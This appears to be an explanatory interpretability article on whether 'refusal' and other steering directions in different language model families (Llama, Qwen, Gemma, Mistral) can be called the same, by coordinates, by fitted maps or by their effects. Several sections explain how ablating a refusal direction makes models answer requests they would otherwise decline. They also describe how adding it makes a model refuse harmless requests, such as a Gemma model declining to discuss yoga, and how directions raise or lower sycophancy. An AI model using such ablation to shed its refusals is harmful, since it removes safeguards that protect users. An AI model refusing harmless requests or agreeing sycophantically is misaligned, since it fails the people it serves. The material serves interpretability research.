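# Comparing functional directions across language model families by what they do

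## What would it mean for two language models to have the same direction?

In research on how language models work internally, a direction is a vector in a model's activation space that changes the model's behaviour when researchers add it to the activations or remove it from them. The best-known example is the refusal direction. Adding it makes a chat model decline harmless requests, and removing it makes the model answer requests that it would otherwise decline. Researchers have found such directions in several model families. A model family is a line of models from one developer that share an architecture, a tokenizer and much of their training, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen. Saying that Llama and Qwen have the same refusal direction can mean at least three things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

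### From text to a direction

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model looks up a list of numbers for each one. That list is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector that a transformer carries for each token and that every layer reads and adds to. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the step from one layer to the next as

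xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + Attnₗ(xₗ) + FFNₗ(xₗ + Attnₗ(xₗ))

Here xₗ is the residual stream at layer l. Attn is the attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and FFN is the feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. The equation leaves out some rescaling steps. After the last layer, a matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token.

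Each block adds its output to the vector instead of overwriting it. If a researcher adds another vector by hand, the later layers receive it in the same form as an earlier block's output and respond to it in the same way.

Take two models that recur in this literature, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The Llama model carries 4,096 numbers per token through 32 layers, the Qwen model 3,584 numbers through 28. Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, extracted a refusal direction in each by the usual method, the difference of means. They ran 100 harmful requests and 100 benign ones through the model, recorded the residual stream at the last token of each prompt at one fixed layer, averaged within each set and subtracted:

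r = (1/|H|) Σ x(p) over prompts p in H − (1/|B|) Σ x(p) over prompts p in B

H is the harmful set and B is the benign set. The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets share on average, such as English grammar or chat formatting, and leaves whatever separates them, including accidental differences. If the harmful prompts happened to be longer, for example, r would partly represent length. r is a native direction, meaning that researchers test it in the same model it came from. The Llama version has 4,096 entries and the Qwen version has 3,584.

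The choice of prompts determines what the vector represents. Contrasting harmful requests with benign ones gives a direction for the kind of request, which is a refusal direction only to the extent that the model refuses the harmful requests and answers the benign ones. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) instead contrasts cases that the model refused with cases that it did not, and in one version averages over every token of the model's written reasoning rather than over the end of the prompt. Since vectors from different contrasts can both be called "refusal directions", researchers comparing Llama and Qwen have to use the same contrast for both to learn anything about the models.

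*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) applied the difference of means separately to 13 chat models, including Qwen and Llama models, and found a working refusal direction in every one. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) starts from the same subtraction. Directions can also be found in other ways, such as from principal components or the weights of a trained classifier. For steering a model's output language, *CLaS-Bench* (2026) found that the difference of means on residual-stream activations beat every other method tested, including plain prompting, across most of the languages.

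### Pushing along a direction, and taking it out

Addition shifts the residual stream by a multiple of the direction:

x′ = x + αr

The number α sets how much of r is added. With α = 1 and r at its original length, the average benign prompt moves exactly to the position of the average harmful prompt. Arditi and colleagues did this at the layer that r came from, at every token position, and the models began to refuse harmless instructions. One Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

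Ablation removes the component of the residual stream that lies along the direction. With r̂ for the direction scaled to length one,

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

In two dimensions, let r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (5, 0). The component of x along r̂ is 3. Adding r̂ with a dose of 2 gives (6.2, 1.6), whose component along r̂ is 5. Ablating r̂ gives (3.2, −2.4), whose component along r̂ is 0, and leaves the part of x perpendicular to r̂ unchanged. Addition tests whether the direction is enough to produce a behaviour, and ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on it.

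The word "ablation" covers several operations. Arditi and colleagues ablated at every layer and every position, so that no later block could write the direction back in. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* applies the same projection at the input of a single layer. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) removes only the deviation from the average, x′ = x − ((x − μ) · d) d, where μ is the mean activation and d the unit direction. This sets the component to its average value instead of zero. If a model's component along r̂ is normally near 7, setting it to zero is a large change, but the same operation would barely affect a model whose component is normally near zero.

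Steering strength is also hard to compare, since activations differ in scale from model to model. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured the average variance per coordinate within a class of texts, at the layer they studied. It was about 0.01 in a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model, so pushes of the same absolute size are not comparable between the two. Sadeghi and Becker therefore set each push as a fraction of the activation vector's length, and even then gave Gemma a tenth of the strength. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) calibrated one steering construction on separate data and arrived at different settings for two models: layer 7 and a coefficient of 15 for a Qwen model, and layer 8 and a coefficient of 10 for a Llama model.

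### Reading is not pushing

A probe instead uses a vector w to compute a score, w · x, from the residual stream x without changing the model. A high score predicts that the concept is present. The evidence is against treating probes and steering directions as interchangeable by default, though researchers often do so because both are vectors of the same dimension.

Sadeghi and Becker built a continuous series of vectors in each of three models, from Llama, Qwen and Gemma. The series starts at the plain difference of means and gradually gives less weight to directions along which examples of the same class vary a lot, as a good classifier should. They used every vector both to read and to steer, and compared steering effects at a fixed amount of disturbance to the model's predictions on unrelated text. The best probes ranked a positive example above a negative one 96 to 98 per cent of the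 time, compared with 60 to 89 per cent for the difference of means. But the difference of means was better for steering. On truthfulness, the vector that read best moved the model's answers only 21 to 64 per cent as far as the difference of means did.

The gap was much smaller on sentiment, where the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, although vectors further along the series steered better than both. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering vector lay nearer the difference of means than the best probe did, so this ordering is unlikely to be an accident of one layer. None of these results concerned refusal.

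*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) offers a reason, which is that probes pick up patterns along directions that later layers hardly respond to. Confining probes to the directions with the largest downstream effect improved steering substantially and lowered median classification accuracy only from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent. A probe can detect a concept in the activations even if the concept doesn't affect the model's behaviour, a possibility that *Representation Without Control* (2026) raises for decisions generally. So if a probe detects harmful requests equally well in Llama and in Qwen, both models contain the information, but pushing the activations along the probe's vector may not make either model refuse.

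### Three claims of sameness

**Coordinate identity** is the claim that two directions are the same because their entries, or the weights that produce them, are the same. Evidence for it would be an entry-by-entry match, or a cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors, 1 if they point the same way) close to 1. The claim makes good sense inside a single model, for example for refusal directions from two different prompt sets. It can also make sense between a model and a lightly fine-tuned copy, because the copy starts with the original's coordinates.

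In the running example, we can't compute a cosine between the two directions because one vector has 4,096 entries and the other has 3,584. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both have 4,096 dimensions and 32 layers, so we could compute a cosine between their refusal directions, but it would not be meaningful because entry 17 in one has no particular relation to entry 17 in the other. (One can even change a model's internal coordinates without changing any of its outputs, as the next section explains.) The models' weights don't give us a way to match the directions either. Kim and Han took their Llama direction from layer 12 and their Qwen direction from layer 21, counting from zero. The residual stream at the input of layer 12 is the sum of the outputs of 25 components, which are the embedding plus an attention and a feed-forward block in each of the twelve earlier layers. At the input of layer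 21, it is the sum of 43 outputs, and nothing pairs the components of one sum with those of the other.

**Correspondence under a fitted map** is the claim that a map fitted between the two activation spaces takes one direction onto the other, at least approximately. Sadeghi and Becker, for instance, ran the same neutral sentences through two models and fitted a linear function that predicts the second model's activations from the first's. This function can map a direction from the first model into the second model's space, where we can compute its cosine with the second model's own direction.

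Kim and Han built a common space by another method. They ran 300 reference prompts, called anchors, through every model and subtracted the average anchor activation from each anchor's activation. They then described each direction by its cosine with each of these centered activations. Each direction becomes a list of 300 numbers, one per anchor, whatever the size of the model, so directions from different models can be compared. The Llama and Qwen refusal directions have a cosine of 0.90 in this space.

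Kim and Han chose the layer in each model to maximise this kind of agreement between families across all ten of their behavioural contrasts, which should push the 0.90 up. Also, 80 of the 300 anchors come from safety benchmarks. In any model that can tell harmful requests from benign ones, a direction that separates them will probably line up with many of those prompts, so part of the agreement may reflect only that both models can make the distinction. Still, not every direction scores high. The directions for scientific reasoning reach only 0.45 between the same two models, and Gemma's refusal direction reaches only 0.26 with Llama's and 0.23 with Qwen's. Any claim that two directions correspond depends on the map, the texts used to fit it and the pair of layers compared. Such a claim is convincing only if the texts were chosen without regard to the concept, the map was also checked on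 texts not used to fit it, and a broken map was shown to do worse.

**Equal effects under intervention** is the claim that two directions change behaviour in the same way when each is applied only in its own model. To test this for Llama and Qwen, one would add each model's own direction at a series of matched doses and count refusals of the same harmless requests, then ablate each direction and count refusals of the same harmful ones. A refusal rate is a number between 0 and 1 in both models, regardless of how many entries the vector has or what each entry represents. The claim can therefore be true even when coordinate identity has no meaning for the two models. The full pattern of these effects is the direction's functional signature, which is covered in its own section below.

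The evidence has to include a control for brute disturbance, since a large enough push in any direction changes what a model writes. When Kim and Han moved Mistral-7B from a dose of −5 to +5 along its native refusal direction, the refusal rate rose from 58 to 89 per cent; along a random vector of the same length it went from 79 to 82. (They counted as a refusal any answer that a safety classifier labelled safe, a generous definition that a second laboratory might not share.)

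The broadest test of this kind across several families concerns judgment rather than refusal. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) asked eight models to support or oppose statements on contested topics. For each model, they found the first principal component of the activations, the single axis along which these vary most, and steered along it. In all eight, adding this direction shifted the stated opinions as expected, and it also shifted the models' ratings of news headlines as positive or negative. The headline ratings are better evidence than the opinions, because Lu and colleagues had set each model's range of steering strengths as the interval over which its opinions changed steadily in one direction. A regular effect on opinions was therefore almost guaranteed, whereas the headlines played no part in setting the range.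 Five of the eight models are Qwen models of different sizes, and Llama, Mistral and Gemma are represented by one model each.

Two directions can have equal effects without corresponding under a map. Gemma seems to be an example, though the evidence comes from different experiments. Its refusal direction matches those of the other models poorly when compared using Kim and Han's anchors, yet Arditi and colleagues could switch refusal on and off in earlier Gemma models, much as they could in Llama and Qwen, using a direction found in each model itself. The anchor method may handle Gemma's activations badly, or Gemma may produce the same behaviour from a differently arranged space. In the second case, comparing geometry alone would have missed the shared function.

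## Why can directions not be matched by their coordinates or weights?

A direction's coordinates depend on the axes along which a model stores its activations, and the model's behaviour does not determine those axes. A researcher can rotate the axes of a trained model and adjust its weights to compensate. The model still gives the same output for every input, but its directions have different coordinates.

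### A two-dimensional case

Suppose a model's residual stream has only two entries and its vocabulary only two words, "yes" and "no". The output matrix holds one vector per word, yes = (1, 0) and no = (0, 1), and a word's score is the dot product of its vector with the residual stream. Adding the direction v = (2, 0) to the residual stream raises the score of "yes" by 2 and does not change the score of "no".

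Now rotate everything by 90 degrees counterclockwise, which turns (a, b) into (−b, a).

| | Original model | Rotated model |
|---|---|---|
| Direction v | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Output vector for "yes" | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Output vector for "no" | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Effect of adding v on "yes" | +2 | +2 |
| Effect of adding v on "no" | 0 | 0 |

The cosine between the old direction and the new one is 0, yet both have the same effect in their own models. This is because a dot product depends only on the lengths of two vectors and the angle between them, and rotating both vectors together changes neither. For example, an activation of (3, 1) in the original model gives scores of 3 for "yes" and 1 for "no". Adding v gives (5, 1), which changes the scores to 5 and 1. In the rotated model, the same activation is (−1, 3), and adding the rotated direction, (0, 2), gives (−1, 5), so the scores are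 again 5 and 1. Ablating the direction leaves scores of 0 and 1 in both models.

Copying the coordinates from one model to the other has the opposite of the effect we wanted. In the original model, adding (0, 2) raises "no" by 2 and doesn't change "yes".

### Which changes a transformer allows

In a transformer, every matrix that touches the residual stream has to change along with it. Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation or reflection, for which QᵀQ = I. *ARO* (2026) states the rule: multiply the matrices that write into the stream by Q on the left, and the matrices that read from it by Qᵀ on the right. A reading matrix W then gives the same result as before:

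(WQᵀ)(Qx) = W(QᵀQ)x = Wx

The attention patterns and the hidden values of the feed-forward blocks therefore stay the same, and only what the blocks write back into the stream is rotated. The output matrix also reads from the stream, so it cancels the rotation and leaves the scores unchanged.

This leaves the normalisation step that sits between the stream and each reader. Llama and Qwen models use RMSNorm, which divides the activation by its root-mean-square size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain γᵢ:

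RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = γᵢ xᵢ / √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d + ε)

Here d is the number of coordinates and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A rotation doesn't change the length of x, so the denominator stays the same, but the rotation can mix coordinates that have different gains. If the first coordinate has a gain of 1 and the second a gain of 3, no pair of per-coordinate gains can reproduce their effect after a 45-degree rotation. The 90-degree rotation in the example above only swaps the coordinates and flips one sign, so swapping the two gains compensates for it.

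Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves the general result that if the gains stay as separate per-coordinate numbers, the only orthogonal coordinate changes an RMSNorm transformer allows are signed permutations, which reorder the coordinates and can flip any of their signs. In d dimensions there are 2^d · d! of these, which is 8 for two dimensions and more than 10^14,000 for 4,096.

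The theorem assumes that the same change applies at every layer and that the weights compensate by the read-and-write rule. It also assumes that no two coordinates have identical gains in every normalisation layer, since such a pair could rotate freely between themselves. Sweeney checked this condition on five public checkpoints (saved sets of model weights). Some pairs had identical gains in individual layers, but no pair did in every layer. The theorem covers only changes to the residual stream's coordinates, not every way two sets of weights can compute the same function.

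Measurements agree with the algebra. Random signed permutations changed no output score of Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B by more than about 0.0001, which is rounding error. Sweeney also relabelled TinyLlama-1.1B and applied the same relabelling to its directions for sentiment, sycophancy and refusal. The steering effects matched the originals to within 0.00003 on average, but the ten largest coordinates of the relabelled directions had almost no overlap with the original ten.

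Older models such as GPT-2 use LayerNorm, which first subtracts the average of the coordinates. Flipping only some of the signs changes that average, so LayerNorm allows permuting the coordinates or flipping all their signs together, but not flipping signs independently. When Sweeney flipped signs independently in GPT-2, the output scores changed by more than 100.

This is consistent with *SliceGPT* (2024), a method for compressing models, which rests on a theorem that *any* orthogonal Q leaves the output unchanged. *SliceGPT* first folds the gains into the neighbouring matrices. A reader W becomes W·diag(γ), where diag(γ) is the matrix with the gains on its diagonal, and every gain becomes 1. The model computes the same function as before, but no operation between the stream and the reader now depends on individual axes, so all rotations are allowed again. LayerNorm models can be rewritten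 in the same way, because subtracting the average is a linear step that neighbouring matrices can also absorb.

*A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an exception in designs that normalise a block's output just before adding it to the stream. The gain then acts directly on what enters the stream, with no reading matrix after it to absorb it, so a general rotation changes the function. Signed permutations still leave the function unchanged, because the gains can be reordered together with the coordinates.

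When we compare directions, we care only about what the model computes, so we have to allow every rotation. Signed permutations are the right group for tracking individual coordinates, for example in a list of the ten most important ones. Some rotation takes any vector to any other vector of equal length, so without the rest of the model, we can learn nothing about a direction's function from its entries beyond its length.

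### What outputs leave undetermined

One might hope to get around this by finding the right coordinate change from the models' behaviour. Sweeney proves that behaviour alone can't supply it. Let A(θ₁, θ₂) be a rule that takes two models and returns the coordinate change relating them, and let θ₂H be the second model after a function-preserving change H. We want two things from the rule. If it uses only the functions, then replacing θ₂ by θ₂H can't affect the answer, since the two have the same outputs:

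A(θ₁, θ₂H) = A(θ₁, θ₂)

But if the answer is to be correct, it has to take the change H into account:

A(θ₁, θ₂H) = H⁻¹A(θ₁, θ₂)

Together these give A = H⁻¹A, which holds only if H is the identity, that is, if no coordinates changed. In the two-dimensional example, the original and rotated models give identical answers to every input, so a rule that uses only their answers must return the same map for both, but the correct map sends v to (2, 0) in one case and to (0, 2) in the other. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), which is about how much of a hidden model an outsider can reconstruct from its outputs, reaches a related impossibility result by the same argument.

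The proof doesn't exclude rules that use the models' internal activations or training history, because these differ between a model and its rotated copy. Sweeney recovered a known relabelling completely from activations on shared text, using as few as 22 tokens in TinyLlama-1.1B. An exact relabelling existed in that test because Sweeney had made it. Two models from separate training runs compute different functions, so there may be no exact map between them. How well an approximate map works is an empirical question, and a section below covers fitted maps between models.

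Whether coordinates match depends heavily on training history. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was trained further from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and when Sweeney matched their coordinates by activations, every coordinate matched the one with the same index in the parent. Against Qwen2-1.5B, which comes from an earlier and separate pretraining run, only 0.2 per cent matched the same index. Using the activations of Qwen2-1.5B, unchanged, to predict those of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave an R² of −0.97 on held-out text, where always guessing the average would score 0. Reordering the coordinates first improved this only to −0.74.

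Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 come from the same developer and have the same width at this size, but their coordinates don't match. Models must share a pretraining run, not just a family, for their coordinates to be comparable. A cosine between refusal directions is therefore meaningful for a base model and its fine-tuned descendant, but generally not for two generations of the same family.

A few coordinates may correspond even across that boundary. In the 0.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, 28 of 896 coordinates kept the same partner and the same relative sign across three kinds of text. In ten of these pairs, the two coordinates had opposite signs. When Sweeney pushed hard on both members of such a pair, in opposite directions as the fit required, the resulting changes in the output scores had an average correlation of 0.185 between the models. When the sign was ignored, the average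 correlation was −0.010. The correspondence therefore looks real but weak, and it covers only 3 per cent of the coordinates, far too few to transfer a direction that is spread across all of them.

### Different widths, depths and tokenizers

The Llama and Qwen vectors have different numbers of coordinates, but this need not reflect a difference in what the models do. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows that one can widen a transformer without changing its function. In the two-dimensional example, one could append a zero to every vector, so that v becomes (2, 0, 0) and yes becomes (1, 0, 0), and then rotate the vectors in three dimensions until no entry is zero. The function therefore determines neither the number of coordinates nor their values.

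The weights offer no natural pairing either. *CrossGMN* (Dayan, Eitan and Maron, 2026) studies how to link the units of two networks with different architectures. Its theory covers simple fully connected networks, where reordering the units of a hidden layer does not change the output. Suppose we link units in a hidden layer of one network to units in a hidden layer of the other, and require the set of links to stay the same however the units on either side are reordered. The only non-empty set that qualifies links every unit in one layer to every unit in the other, so it does not identify any particular pair.

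Researchers can choose which layers to link in this construction. Dayan and colleagues join each layer of a network with five hidden layers to two consecutive layers of a network with ten. The equivalent for language models is to pair layers by relative depth, a layer's position as a fraction of the total number of layers. This convention can conflict with the data. For example, the layers that Kim and Han chose for Llama and Qwen lie at relative depths of 0.38 and 0.75.

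Tokenizers also differ between model families. If two models had the same vocabulary, we could use their output vectors as reference points, as we did above with "yes" and "no", because v raises "yes" and leaves "no" unchanged in any coordinates. But different families split text differently. One tokenizer may keep a word whole where another splits it in two, so some rows of the embedding and output matrices have no counterpart in the other model, and the seventh token of a sentence may cover different letters in each model. Researchers can still match positions that don't depend on tokenization, such as the end of the prompt.

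### What a cosine near zero tells us

To interpret a cosine between two models of the same width, such as Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, we need to know what chance would give. Take two unit vectors pointing in independent random directions, and turn the axes so that the first is (1, 0, …, 0). The cosine is now just the first entry of the second vector. The squares of that vector's d entries add up to 1 and no entry is special, so each square is 1/d on average. The cosines therefore scatter around zero with a standard deviation of

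1/√d

In d = 4096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016, and about 95 per cent of random pairs have a cosine between −0.031 and 0.031.

Suppose that the refusal directions of Llama and Mistral had a cosine of 0.01. We would expect a value of about this size if the two directions were unrelated, but also if they did exactly the same thing and Mistral's coordinates were randomly rotated relative to Llama's. The cosine therefore gives us no reason to favour one explanation over the other.

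Matching by coordinates can fail even without a full rotation. Sweeney calculates that if every coordinate has the right partner but the signs are random, the cosine between a direction and its sign-scrambled copy again averages zero. Its standard deviation is 1/√d if the direction's weight is spread evenly over all d coordinates, but 0.25 if the weight is spread evenly over only sixteen, so 0.016 is too strict a yardstick for very concentrated vectors.

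For directions that are well spread out, a cosine as large as 0.3 would be about 19 standard deviations from zero and would need an explanation. The most obvious one is that the weights share an origin.

### A subspace taken from another model

All this would matter little if separately trained models tended to settle on similar coordinates anyway. Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, tested this with a control in small transformers. They trained one-layer models with a residual stream of 128 entries to add numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112. Each model learned the task in two artificial languages with no tokens in common. They analysed 20 models that differed in their random initialisation and had all learned the task almost perfectly.

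For each language, they averaged the residual stream at the equals sign over all sums with the same answer, which gave 113 average vectors. The eight directions along which these vectors vary most span the language's answer subspace. They then ablated all eight directions of such a subspace at once, instead of a single direction, by replacing the part of the activations that lies in that subspace with its average. They measured how much accuracy the model lost.

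At the end of the model, removing a language's own answer subspace lowered its accuracy by 0.992. Removing the subspace of the *other* language in the same model did nearly the same damage, 0.989, which leaves the model at about the level of guessing. The subspace for the same language from a separately initialised model lowered accuracy by 0.001, exactly as much as a random subspace. The geometry agrees with this. On a scale where 1 means identical, the two languages' subspaces within one model overlapped by 0.944, those of separate models by 0.216, and random ones by 0.211. (Chance isn't near zero here because eight-dimensional subspaces in 128 dimensions always overlap somewhat.)

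The models shared an architecture, a task and a width, and all solved the task with the same kind of Fourier mechanism, in which numbers act as angles on a circle. They were about as alike as models can be without sharing an initialisation, yet nothing carried over between them in raw coordinates. Riemenschneider and Frank didn't try to fit a map between the models first, so we can't tell from their result whether the subspaces would correspond after alignment.

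The random control matters more in another version of the experiment, where the models also learned to give the larger of two numbers. There the foreign subspace lowered accuracy by 0.229, but a random subspace lowered it by 0.234, so the drop is not evidence of partial transfer.

The experiment also shows that a cosine near zero can be informative when the vectors share coordinates. In a single model trained only on addition, the vectors for the same answer in the two languages had an average cosine of 0.015, even though both lay in nearly the same subspace. Since both languages use the same axes, the model represented the same number differently in each. When training also included the larger-of-two task, the cosine rose to 0.843.

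### Checking that a difference is more than coordinates

The opposite mistake is to attribute every difference between two networks to their coordinates. In *Beyond Coordinate Gauge*, Truong and Phan (2026) examined what differences remain after accounting for coordinates ("gauge" is a physics term for an arbitrary choice of description). They trained five small image classifiers on handwritten digits, with different random seeds, and compared all 20 ordered pairs of a donor and a recipient. These classifiers are very different from language models, but the way Truong and Phan checked their comparison applies directly to language models too.

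They first fitted a Procrustes map, the rotation or reflection that brings the donor's activations as close as possible to the recipient's on a set of calibration images. They used this map to move the donor's final classifying layer into the recipient's coordinates, correcting for the difference between the two networks' average activations. The moved layer reproduced the donor's scores to about 15 decimal places when applied to the donor's own activations in the new coordinates, which rules out an error in the conversion as the source of any later mismatch. The scores were still off by about 13 per cent when the layer was applied to the recipient's activations for new images.

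That error could have come from parts of the map that the data didn't determine. The activations effectively filled only 45 to 50 of their 512 dimensions, and the fit leaves the rotation arbitrary in the rest. Truong and Phan randomised the arbitrary part and measured the scores again. The scores didn't change, so the error comes from the part of the map that the data did determine.

Next they tested whether the donors could be told apart by function. For each pair, they computed the average score that the moved layer gave to each digit when the recipient processed images of each digit. This 10-by-10 table is the donor's fingerprint. They built reference and test fingerprints from separate sets of images, neither of which overlapped with the calibration images, and subtracted the average reference fingerprint for each recipient. All 20 test fingerprints were closest to the right donor. The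 p-value of 0.0083 is the smallest possible with five networks, because five labels can be shuffled in only 120 ways. Fingerprints based only on accuracy for each digit identified donors no better than chance, so the result doesn't simply reflect which networks were better at which digits.

Truong and Phan also report correcting an error in an earlier version, in which each test fingerprint had contributed to the average that they subtracted from it. The correction reduced the smallest margin between the right donor and the nearest wrong one only from 0.884 to 0.862. Before any subtraction, however, the margins were between 0.006 and 0.011, on a scale where 0 means identical fingerprints. The five networks therefore behaved almost alike once aligned, and the identification depends on small differences that the subtraction made visible. An important difference from a functional signature is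 that Truong and Phan recorded these fingerprints without intervening on any activation.

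## What is a functional signature, and how is it measured?

A functional signature is a table of the effects that a direction has on a model's behaviour. To fill in an entry, a researcher measures some behaviour with and without an intervention and takes the difference. The entries describe what the model does, so we can compare a table from Llama with one from Qwen.

### A table of effects

For a direction in a given model, each entry is

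E(p, ρ, l, t, R) = R(p; ρ, l, t) − R(p; 0)

Here p is the prompt, ρ is the dose, l is the layer and t is the token position or positions at which the researcher intervenes. R is the readout, the quantity the researcher measures, and R(p; 0) is its value without intervention. An ablation goes into the same table, as an entry without a dose.

In an invented example, a model has a 0.02 probability of refusing to explain how to sharpen a kitchen knife. Adding its refusal direction at layer 12, at every token and with a dose of 0.1, raises the probability to 0.45, so the entry is the difference, 0.43. Adding the same dose at layer 25 gives a different entry, and so does using a different readout, such as a score for the fluency of the answer.

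We subtract each model's unsteered rate because models behave differently even without steering. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user thinks. They showed two models a user's philosophical opinion and offered two answers, one of which agreed with it. Without steering, Gemma 2 27B preferred the agreeing answer 59.7 per cent of the time and Qwen 3 32B 84 per cent. Subtraction removes this difference, but Qwen's rate can still rise by only 16 points, however strongly a direction promotes agreement.

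The full table is too large to measure, so researchers measure slices of it. Even at a single token position, 100 prompts, seven doses, 32 layers and four readouts give 89,600 entries. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) tried every layer and seven doses but intervened only at the last token of the prompt. Kelkar and colleagues steered at all token positions but at only one layer per model. Two signatures can match on one slice and differ elsewhere, so researchers who report a match should state which slice they measured.

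### Readouts that mean the same in both models

A readout is comparable between models if we can define it without referring to either model's internals. Examples include a model's refusal rate, the probability that it writes a particular string, and the score a judge gives its answer. Raw activations and token IDs are not comparable, because coordinates and vocabularies differ between families.

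Yu and colleagues used the probabilities of shared strings. They gave each model a moral questionnaire on which people rate statements from 1 to 5, took the model's scores for the five digits, converted these into probabilities that add up to 1, and computed the expected rating:

S = 1·p(1) + 2·p(2) + 3·p(3) + 4·p(4) + 5·p(5)

If a model gives 3 a probability of 0.4 and 4 a probability of 0.6, its expected rating is 3.6. If steering changes these to 0.2 and 0.8, the rating rises to 3.8. The readout registers this change even though the most likely answer is 4 both times. But it ignores everything outside the five digits, so it produces a rating even when the model was about to write something else entirely.

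Two sensible readouts can rank the same effects differently. Kelkar and colleagues steered both models with a vector built from sycophantic and honest answers, and with "role vectors", which represent the difference between the model playing a role and the model as its usual assistant. They report how much steering changed both the log-odds of the agreeing answer (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the other answer's) and how often the model preferred that answer.

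| Vector | Gemma, log-odds | Gemma, rate (points) | Qwen, log-odds | Qwen, rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy vector, subtracted | −0.88 | −8.9 | −1.97 | −20.9 |
| Skeptic, added | −0.71 | −9.6 | −1.82 | −18.1 |
| Devil's Advocate, added | −0.52 | −8.7 | −2.27 | −16.6 |
| Judge, added | −0.56 | −9.3 | −1.70 | −4.4 |

The Judge vector has three times as large an effect on Qwen as on Gemma when measured by log-odds, but less than half as large an effect when measured by rate. The rate changes only when a question's log-odds cross zero, and Qwen starts further from zero, at 3.00 on average against Gemma's 1.01. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Skeptic vector changed Qwen's log-odds by about as much as the Judge vector did but lowered the rate four times as far. The two vectors must have spread their effects differently over the questions, which is a good reason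 to keep the entries for single prompts as well as their average.

A judge's score is comparable only if the same judge applies the same rubric to both models, and the judge can be wrong. Kelkar and colleagues tested steered Qwen on 16 factual claims, half of them false. A keyword matcher credited it with 9 correct answers under the sycophancy vector. When an AI grader reread the answers, it found the correct fact in all 16. The matcher had, for instance, classed a plain agreement that 2 + 2 = 4 as hedging. (The grader knew which vector had produced each answer, so this is not a blind check either.)

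### Putting doses on one scale

Since activations differ in scale from model to model, Yu and colleagues divide the length of the push by the average length of the activations:

ρ = α / nₗ

Here α is the length of the push and nₗ is the average length of the activations at layer l. They estimated nₗ by running 10,000 web documents through each model and recording the activation at the last token. They used the same seven doses in every model, from −0.20 to 0.20, where a negative dose pushes against the direction.

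They stopped at 0.20 to avoid damaging the models. At that dose, none of the 11 models they checked lost more than 2.25 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. At 0.40, one lost 5.2 points. The check has little value for one of the 11, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, because it scored only 26.45 per cent before any steering. Guessing among the four options would score about 25 per cent, so damage to the model would barely lower its score.

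Relative doses make models comparable but can distort comparisons between layers, because activations tend to get longer with depth. One unit of ρ is then a longer push at a late layer than at an early one. If a push of length 1 has the same effect at both layers, the effect per unit of ρ is larger at the late one. Yu and colleagues therefore used the raw length α to choose the best layer within each model, and ρ to compare models.

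Other studies scale the dose to the model's usual activations. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, used multiples of the difference of means at its original length, so a dose of 1 equals the distance between the mean activations of the two conditions. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, used multiples of a feature's strongest activations on ordinary text.

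These scales can disagree with relative length. Suppose the averages for harmful and harmless prompts lie 5 per cent of an activation's length apart in one model and 20 per cent in another. A relative dose of 0.20 moves an average harmless prompt exactly to the harmful average in the second model, but four times as far as needed in the first. Neither scale is correct in general, but Sadeghi and Becker had to give Gemma a tenth of the relative strength, which suggests that relative length alone doesn't equalise the disturbance. It would be best to report the dose on both scales, together with a measure of damage.

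### How far apart are two curves?

If we hold everything but the dose constant, the signature reduces to a dose-response curve. In the invented example below, the effect is the increase in the refusal rate.

| Dose | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect in model A | 0 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Effect in model B | 0 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| A minus B | 0 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
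| B divided by A | – | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.94 |

The largest raw gap between the curves is 0.25, which is big for a refusal rate, but their correlation is 0.92. Correlation ignores size, so it would be exactly 1 if all of B's effects were a tenth of A's. It is also high for almost any two curves that rise with the dose. For example, A's curve has a correlation of 0.98 with a straight line that rises with the dose.

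Comparing slopes does take size into account. The best-fitting lines through the origin have slopes of 1.73 for A and 1.25 for B, so B responds 28 per cent less per unit of dose. But the slopes don't show that B almost catches up with A by the last dose.

We now shift B's curve by 0.1, comparing A at each dose with B at a dose 0.1 higher. At A's first four doses, its effects are 0, 0.10, 0.35 and 0.60, and B's are 0.02, 0.10, 0.36 and 0.61. The curves differ by at most 0.02, and by at most 0.01 at the three doses above zero.

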